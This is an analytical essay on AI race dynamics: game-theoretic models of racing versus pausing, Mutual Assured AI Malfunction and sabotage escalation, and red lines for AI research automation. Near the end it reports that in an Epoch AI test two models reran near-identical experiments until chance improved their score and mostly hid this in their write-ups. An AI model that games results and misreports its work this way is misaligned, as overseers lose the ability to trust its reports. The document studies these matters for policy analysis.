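Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model of the choice between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. That advantage runs from 0, when it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, when the winner takes all. The other inputs are the harm a catastrophe would cause, the gap in capability between the two states, and the uncertainty of the technology, which affects how reliably a lead turns into victory.

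The model has four possible "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma falls within this world.
- In Trust, the states face an assurance game.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, racing while the other does not raises a state's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 82 percent. The formulas give Preemption if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2 because racing gives a less reliable advantage. A smaller winner's advantage also makes pausing easier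 to sustain.

If one state is far enough ahead to win nine times out of ten when both are equally careful, costs between about 1 and 3.7 produce Subversion. The leader gains little by rushing, but the laggard is unlikely to win unless it does. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy technologies before making them safe, suggests that this danger is limited. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

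These thresholds look low for anyone who takes extinction seriously, but whether an arrangement holds depends on how governments see the harm. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it as great. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic AI risks, and the safety institutes that several governments later founded. This is good evidence of concern but weaker evidence that a government would give up a lead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that sees a winner's advantage close to 1.

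The model's "pause" is also less like a moratorium than the word suggests. A state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but with maximum safety, and somebody still wins. Pausing therefore appeals to a front-runner, which keeps its lead and will probably get the prize without the risk. A real halt would require it to give up that prize, perhaps for decades. So the results support an agreement to proceed carefully more directly than an agreement to stop.

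### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that rivals can behave worse when they know more about each other.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity toward one another. At 0, they don't mind who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

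Two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, so the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. Public information is dangerous when it shows the teams that they are close, because the winner's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

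More teams usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, it rises to 60 percent even if the teams have no information, and to about 67 percent in the other two cases. Less enmity always reduces the risk. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than skill, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, so more information is not always harmful.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model so that luck also matters. States that learn they are close still cut safety drastically, but states that learn they are far apart compete less. The second effect is larger unless small leads are very likely to decide the race, so public information is usually safer than private information. More knowledge might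 have helped in the case of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

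Racing is the only equilibrium when its risk of disaster is low, and pacing, in which firms advance only as fast as safety research allows, is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either can happen. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a race and by 10 percent if they kept level with safety. If they start out level with safety, they do better by pacing when racing carries a disaster risk of at least about 10 percent a year. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

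In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, each team sets its safety level once, so what it learns about a rival can only affect how much it skimps on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. An arrangement should therefore expose cheating quickly while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead. This is difficult because evidence that a project has broken a limit is also evidence of its progress.

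The chance to respond is worth less as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive and end the game. In the simplest version, each country sticks to one pace, and restraint lasts if its benefits before AGI arrives outweigh the temptation to win. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given round rises from 5 to 50 percent, those benefits must be 19 times as large to offset the same temptation. An arrangement that works comfortably today could therefore fail later, even if neither side's intentions change.

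### Politics, firms and mistakes

All these models treat each state or firm as a single rational actor. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term benefits ahead of what is best for the country. Suppose a leader who expects to leave office before a catastrophe happens counts only half the harm. In the second row of the table, the payoff from racing alone then rises from −20 to +34, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

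Companies may give even less weight to the harm from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier. If a company's own ruin is about as bad for it as winning is good, then in the worked example it has a reason to race alone whenever the risk is below 50 percent. A government could therefore sincerely want to keep an agreement that its leading laboratory wants to break.

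Misperception can undermine an agreement even between governments that want one. If one government puts p at 5 percent and the other at 12 percent, the first sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The second would have preferred joint restraint, but if it expects the first to race, it races too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share a view of the risks and benefits, which is doubtful for a technology whose capabilities are so hard to measure.

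People may not respond to the size of a risk as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person race over several rounds. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe move added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people played unsafely.

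The opponent's last move mattered much more. Seeing an unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of making one in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was statistically weaker. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not test fear of a shared catastrophe. It does suggest that one visible breach could lead to others faster than a calculation of the consequences would predict.

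Most of the models also have only two players. With more than two, a state must trust all of its rivals. If it is 80 percent confident in each of five rivals, and their choices are independent, it can be only about 33 percent confident that all five will hold back. Adding members to an agreement may bring more of the world's compute under its limits, but it also gives every member more reason to doubt that the limits will hold.

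## Deterring a rival's project by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, requires much less trust than an agreement. Each power keeps its own AI projects and still distrusts the others, but expects them to disable any project that looks like a bid for a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the name to recall mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed itself.

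### Why rivals would interfere

A state that starts an intelligence recursion may lose control of the resulting AI, which could kill its rivals along with everyone else, or it may keep control and soon be able to dictate terms to them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, and that the rivals will therefore act before they know which one will occur.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any particular weapon than about one state's ability to invent and build new ones faster than everyone else. Promises of good behaviour from that state would not help, since it could later break them. Even its allies would have reason to object to its project, since a loss of control over the AI would threaten them too.

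Rivals also have the means to interfere. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Laboratory security is poor. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default situation, which needs no treaty, because the motive and the means already exist. They deny that they are calling for attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads their paper as predicting that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep any state from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone, and as recommending that states preserve this situation as the safest likely route to superintelligence. Someone could easily accept the prediction but reject the recommendation.

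The prediction depends on how large a gap advanced AI would open between rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and that it could probably steal American model weights if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in ability. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted weight theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

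Even a large gap might not threaten a nuclear power's survival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm one. He argues that the attack would be extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep their controls off any network. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so mere fear of such an attack could lead to sabotage.

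### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder with five levels:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival's project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which disrupts the project while hiding who did it.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts it openly but without physical force.
4. Physical attack on the facilities the project depends on.
5. Wider hostilities, which threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

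A state would normally start with mild measures and escalate only if those failed. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that going slowly gives the rival a chance to back down, and that the attacker may not know whether a mild measure is enough until it has tried one. He also distinguishes the threat to attack the project itself, which is deterrence by denial, from the threat of wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder, which is deterrence by punishment.

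### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has the weapon it fears, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The timing is similar, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do.

A formula from Tan shows why retaliation cannot do the same job in an AI race. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the strike. Striking first pays only if the value of success exceeds

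V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 50 percent, that threshold is 1,020. If the enemy protects its missiles better and π falls to 10 percent, the threshold rises to 9,100, and doubling D raises it again to 18,100. Very destructive weapons that can survive an attack therefore make waiting attractive. In Tan's AI race, the winner dominates in every field, so the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. A threat can therefore work only before one side wins, which is when MAIM would apply it.

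MAIM also borrows from the Cold War the idea that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, because a side that could shield itself might be tempted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the treaty as a precedent for an understanding not to fortify data centres. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

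The precedent supports only part of the proposal. The superpowers left their cities exposed but took great care to protect the missiles they would use to retaliate. MAIM would leave the contested projects themselves exposed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that succeed. He is right about the logic, but a country would survive losing a data centre, so a failure of MAIM need not be as terrible as a failure of MAD. For the same reason, leaders might be less afraid to attack.

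Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work:

- a clear red line
- visible attacks
- clear attribution
- retaliatory forces that survive a first strike
- retaliation that reliably succeeds
- weapons that do not act on their own
- a shared understanding of all this

They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and is doubtful on the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test, because MAD worked even though its assumptions did not fully hold in practice, and because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. MAIM therefore does not need a retaliatory force that can survive an attack. But for the threat of pre-emption to deter a rival, a state must still be able to detect the dangerous project, know when to act, and do enough damage, and the rival must expect all this in advance.

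### Keeping the standoff steady

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the default situation to stay stable on its own, and they recommend several measures to maintain it. First, the powers should make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that a government that discovers an intruder in an AI data centre can recognise an attempt to stop a project and not mistake it for the start of a war.

Proponents of this kind of deterrence also want large data centres built in remote places, as many of the superpowers' missile silos were, so that an attack would not endanger a city. This would save lives if deterrence failed. It would also make an attack easier to order, which makes the threat more credible but restraint in a crisis less certain.

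An understanding between rivals not to harden their AI projects would keep the threat of sabotage believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat to fire missiles at them, which would be dangerously unstable between nuclear powers. Delaney infers that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects.

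Transparency would reduce each side's dependence on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and the inspections are supposed to reveal them. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by pointing out that intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects without any agreement. A state could rely on spying to support its early threats, and might then use those threats to gain better access.

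Joint off-switches would let several powers each shut down a dangerous project by an agreed method, so none would need to break into it. But a state could also use such a switch to cripple a competitor or gain an advantage in a war. The parties would therefore have to agree on who may use it and on what evidence, which would make the arrangement close to a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan aims for slow, jointly supervised recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that a deterrence regime gives rivals a reason to build the means to do so. Delaney agrees that both countries would want better verification once such a regime existed.

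This is the most attractive part of the plan because it gives the threats a purpose beyond indefinite stalemate. But the threats work best while AI development needs a few huge, exposed sites. Sabotage becomes harder if development can later use less compute or move to scattered and fortified sites. The powers will have to agree on limits before that happens, and nobody has shown how long they have.

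### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions drawn from the literature on deterrence, particularly Mazarr's earlier work. He calls the state that makes the threat the "deterrer" and its target the "deterred party".

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it, according to Abecassis? |
|---|---|
| The unwanted act requires crossing a red line | Probably not |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Probably not |
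| The deterrer can communicate the line clearly | Probably not |
| The deterrer's capability is credible | Doubtful, since sabotage may only cause delay |
| The deterrer's will is credible | Doubtful for overt attacks |
| The threatened cost outweighs the possible gains | Doubtful without wider punishment |
| The deterred party responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain |

The three conditions about red lines raise separate problems, which the next section covers. Even with a perfect red line, MAIM would still have to meet the other four conditions.

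Responsiveness, the last condition, requires only that leaders weigh consequences. Abecassis thinks caution could help MAIM here. A government might refuse to risk a huge investment on a project that its rival would probably wreck, even if the expected value favoured trying. Fear or domestic politics could push it the other way. Private companies complicate matters further, because a government may let them continue for fear that interfering would make it lose the race. Abecassis also doubts that either power is content with the present balance. China wants to match or surpass the United States, and some Americans want to use AI to stay ahead.

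### Delay or denial

"Assured malfunction" would require very reliable sabotage, and Abecassis doubts that states can achieve it. Developers who discover interference can go back to an earlier version of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes stop development in an exercise. He admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the exercises' designers and players believe.

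Mazarr says, as he did earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that few places can run a frontier project and that its supply chain is fragile. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Stopping the leading project does not require destroying every AI chip in a country, but it does require enough damage that the project cannot move elsewhere.

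In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if sabotage works perfectly. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. The worked example in the previous section showed that this is strictly true only if trying has no downside. But Abecassis doubts that even delay and expense would deter a government that believes it is competing for permanent security or world dominance.

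Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent the project. A state that expects sabotage must divert money from research to protection. It may also avoid the methods, particularly intelligence recursion, that are most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortifies its project and refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

This reply successfully defends sabotage as a way to slow a rival's project, which is a more modest claim than deterrence. Slowing a project may still matter. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, it falls three months behind, provided its rival carries on undisturbed. If both suffer the same delay, they keep their relative positions but have more time for safety research. Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that no state would continue a bid for dominance once it expected such a strong response.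 They offer no comparable case, and the exercises Abecassis describes suggest the opposite.

### Attribution

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state may not know who attacked it. AI could imitate another country's methods, and an attack might come from a system with no clear operator. Under MAD, this uncertainty would be a serious weakness, since a state can't retaliate against an unknown attacker.

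Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage discourages a project even if no one can identify the saboteur. This is correct for deterrence by denial. A company that expects to lose a year's work has less reason to begin, and the loss is about the same whether the saboteur was in Beijing or Moscow.

However, unlike denial, the escalation ladder requires the victim to know that it was sabotaged and by whom. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, when other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can themselves show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous breakdown does not show this, because the victim may blame bad engineering or the wrong country. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has less hope of competing in AI. If Russia did so and the United States blamed China, the two leading powers could start to escalate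 over sabotage that neither had carried out.

Secrecy also makes sabotage more tempting. In his paper for the RAND collection, Mueller notes that a state trying to protect its own AI development by threatening retaliation will have little effect on covert attackers who expect to stay hidden. Under MAIM, sabotage can therefore stop a project without being attributed, but keeping the sabotage within limits requires attribution.

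### Will and escalation

A threat of sabotage will not deter a rival that can deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be a more serious attack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and if Washington expected this, it would ignore their threats.

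Rendall and colleagues share these doubts about attacking a nuclear-armed rival, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction is less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to make the threats MAIM depends on.

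Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer for the lower levels of the ladder. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they don't need much strategic foresight to begin. That makes espionage and covert sabotage believable, but it does not show that a president would authorise an open attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the complaint by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They reply that a bid for total dominance is coercive, and that disrupting it is self-defence. Many people might agree, but the reply doesn't address the risk of war, which depends on how the target sees the attack. A government that regards its own project as defensive will see sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its soil.

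They add, rightly, that attitudes can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now consider AI training legitimate and missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. The upper levels would deter someone only if both governments changed their minds before a crisis, and in much the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without an exact red line. They cite American generals who have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals do appear to have been cautious. But the same vague threat might cover the data centres and power supplies that China would be expected to attack under MAIM. The example therefore supports the use of ambiguous threats, but it also weakens the case that China would carry out its threat of sabotage.

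The United States could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would fortify its AI projects, conceal their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Unlike MAIM, it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

### Whether MAIM or the race is to blame

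Many of the risks that critics attribute to MAIM would exist without it. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM requires states to observe one another's progress, which is hard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a frightened government that cannot see its rival's progress might attack with or without a written doctrine.

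They are right that this danger comes with any serious race. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study it as a general problem of preventive war, including wars to secure the advantages of AGI and wars to deny them to a rival. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, attributes most of the danger to the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. So it would be unfair to compare MAIM with a calm world in which nobody has thought of sabotage.

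MAIM also shouldn't be credited with everything that might calm such a race, since clearer communication and inspections could help even states that had promised never to attack each other's projects. The disputed parts are those MAIM adds, a standing threat of pre-emption and a deliberate policy of leaving projects exposed. Mazarr and his colleagues feared in their original RAND essay, which he quotes, that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja show that this fear would exist without MAIM, but they don't show that an open threat would reduce it.

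### Resilience as an alternative

Several RAND researchers would make AI projects harder to attack, the opposite of what MAIM recommends. In Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough not to fall far behind, and disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. Society as a whole would prepare for AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape control, for instance with stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery. As in the Cold War, an attacker would have to expect that its victim could still retaliate.

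*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar proposal. It proposes that the United States strengthen its AI ecosystem and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can get through the transition safely however it unfolds. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

The choice between MAIM and resilience depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, often with years between a discovery and its practical use. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will, and threatening to attack at such a moment would create danger for no benefit. He also sees little sign that either government currently expects a sudden strategic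 defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to produce superintelligence within months or years, fast enough for one state to leave the others behind.

If they are right, resilience has a serious drawback, because fortifications protect reckless projects as well as cautious ones, and a promise not to pre-empt leaves other countries with no good response when somebody starts a recursion. But if Mazarr is right, MAIM could turn ordinary competition into a series of attacks. Delaney's analysis implies that MAIM works only if progress is fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough for its rival to notice and respond.

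Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The product of the three is about 25 percent, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his own definitions, such a delay needs only the first two steps, which multiply to 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is better understood as the chance that China's sabotage also makes the United States back down. All three inputs are one researcher's judgement, but they are useful because a reader who disagrees can change them.

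### Compared with a single project

MAIM makes it harder for any one actor to gain sole control, but a project that succeeded would no longer need to worry about sabotage. MAIM requires less demanding verification than most shared arrangements because it can start with ordinary espionage. A project already in sole control would have no rivals to inspect, but while pursuing control it would need to know how close its rivals were to attacking it.

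On stability, Delaney compares three futures: MAIM leads to a joint slowdown, MAIM leads to nuclear war, or the United States races ahead unopposed. Suppose an American official values a safe future under American dominance at 100, a safe future shared with China at 90, and a nuclear war or an AI that escapes control at 0. Suppose also that slowing down raises the chance of making superintelligence safe from 60 to 80 percent. A slowdown without war then has an expected value of 72, compared with 60 for the race, so the official should prefer MAIM if its risk of nuclear war is below about 17 percent.

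If safety is harder, and slowing down raises the chance of success from 20 to 50 percent, the acceptable risk of war rises to about 56 percent. These invented figures favour the single project because they assume an American race would carry no risk of war. An official in Beijing might put little value on a future under American dominance, and would then accept a still higher risk of war to prevent it.

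## Choosing a red line and noticing when it is crossed

A government that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate is an intelligence recursion. A red line that late forbids very little useful AI, but it may leave little time to respond, and a foreign government would struggle to detect when it was crossed. Earlier lines are mostly easier to monitor, but they forbid more useful AI. The judgements in this table are rough because nobody has good figures for breakout time.

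| Red line | Visibility without consent | Breakout time left | Useful AI forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Very low | Weeks to years (disputed) | Only fully automated AI research |
| Named dangerous capabilities | Low | Uncertain, probably somewhat longer | In practice, many new general-purpose models |
| Training above a compute threshold | Moderate | Months to years, shrinking as algorithms improve | All larger models, including harmless ones |
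| Concentrations of chips | High for large sites | Probably years, if the cap is low | Large cloud services and some scientific computing |
| Chip manufacture | High | Longest, except for chips already made | Most growth in AI |

### From recursion back to chip factories

Under a recursion line, companies could still sell AI and use it in their research, provided that people took part in that research. But recursion happens in software, so a data centre running AI researchers may look much like one that answers customers' questions. Abecassis adds that permitted work, such as autonomous software development, could be extremely close to a decisive cyberweapon.

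A red line drawn at specific dangerous capabilities would be crossed somewhat earlier. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six such "tripwires", mainly for companies to apply to their own models. They include the ability to guide a nonexpert through making a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon, and the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under the proposal, a company whose model reaches a tripwire must have strong safeguards in place, or delay the model until they are.

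Karnofsky suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to walk an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. If the model fails, it probably lacks the capability. A model that passes might still be less dangerous in the real world than the test suggests, but Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility of danger because no harder test would be available.

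A rival state could not run these tests without the model, and even good access may not give a clear answer. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's help and could read the model's raw reasoning, but found that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated the results (METR, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimates, measured by how long a task would take a person, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. If invited testers get a range that wide, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better.

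A capability line would also forbid more than its wording suggests. Abecassis points out that AI abilities improve together, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, so they might cross a line by accident.

A compute threshold limits the processing power that anyone may use to train a model, so it doesn't depend on testing. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times the permitted amount, and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. A state that starts at the threshold would then need about 3.3 years to train the dangerous model. If better algorithms also triple what the same compute can achieve each year, it would need only 1.9 years. A state that already owned enough chips could train the model in a single run, so the threshold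 would delay it only if something also limited its stock of chips.

Compute can be a poor guide to progress, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, notes that DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using, and that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. He wants intelligence services to track not only compute but also algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy. That would help them judge a rival's progress more accurately, but a threat that depends on half a dozen indicators is hard to explain to that rival.

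Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring the trained model instead of the compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

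A red line based on perplexity would reflect better algorithms, but it would miss most of what developers do to a model after its initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Abecassis raises the same problem for any line that relies on testing a model during development. Later training, or software that lets the model use tools and work in many steps, can take it across the line after inspectors have approved it.

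A cap on the number of chips in one place would be easier to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Both counts probably miss some sites. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 10 megawatts would run nearly 7,000 chips. Lowering the cap from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would lengthen breakout time but mean watching 20 or 30 times as many sites. Developers could also get around the cap by linking many sites that were each below it.

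Chip manufacturing is the earliest of the five lines. Abecassis recommends drawing the line at advanced chip fabrication or at concentrations of compute, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. The line's breadth matters less to him because he wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether. But a ban on making chips would not affect the chips already in use.

An early line also has a political drawback, because the United States and China have both already crossed it. It is usually easier to deter a rival from starting something than to make it dismantle what it has built. Abecassis asks why states don't already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, but leaves the question for future research.

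### How much of AI research is automatic

The recursion line has become harder to locate as AI has taken over more of the work of AI research. Abecassis warned in 2025 of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches a forbidden act in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. AI research can be automated in many such steps. Epoch AI, a research group, divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI can automate. There is no obvious total score at which a rival should attack.

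By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes agents that studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Over about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

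OpenAI's situation is similar. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents did little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out the later stages of training for another model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Luna is smaller than Sol and not its successor, so this was not recursive self-improvement.

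The best evidence that the line remains uncrossed is an Epoch AI test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, while Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and mostly hid this in their write-ups. Newer models that seemed to know the paper did better but still fell short of the human technique.

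Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but stress that it is improving fast. They tested only one task, and stronger models are now publicly available. Their finding also makes the red line harder to monitor, because a government that stole an AI's report on its own research could badly overestimate what the AI had achieved.

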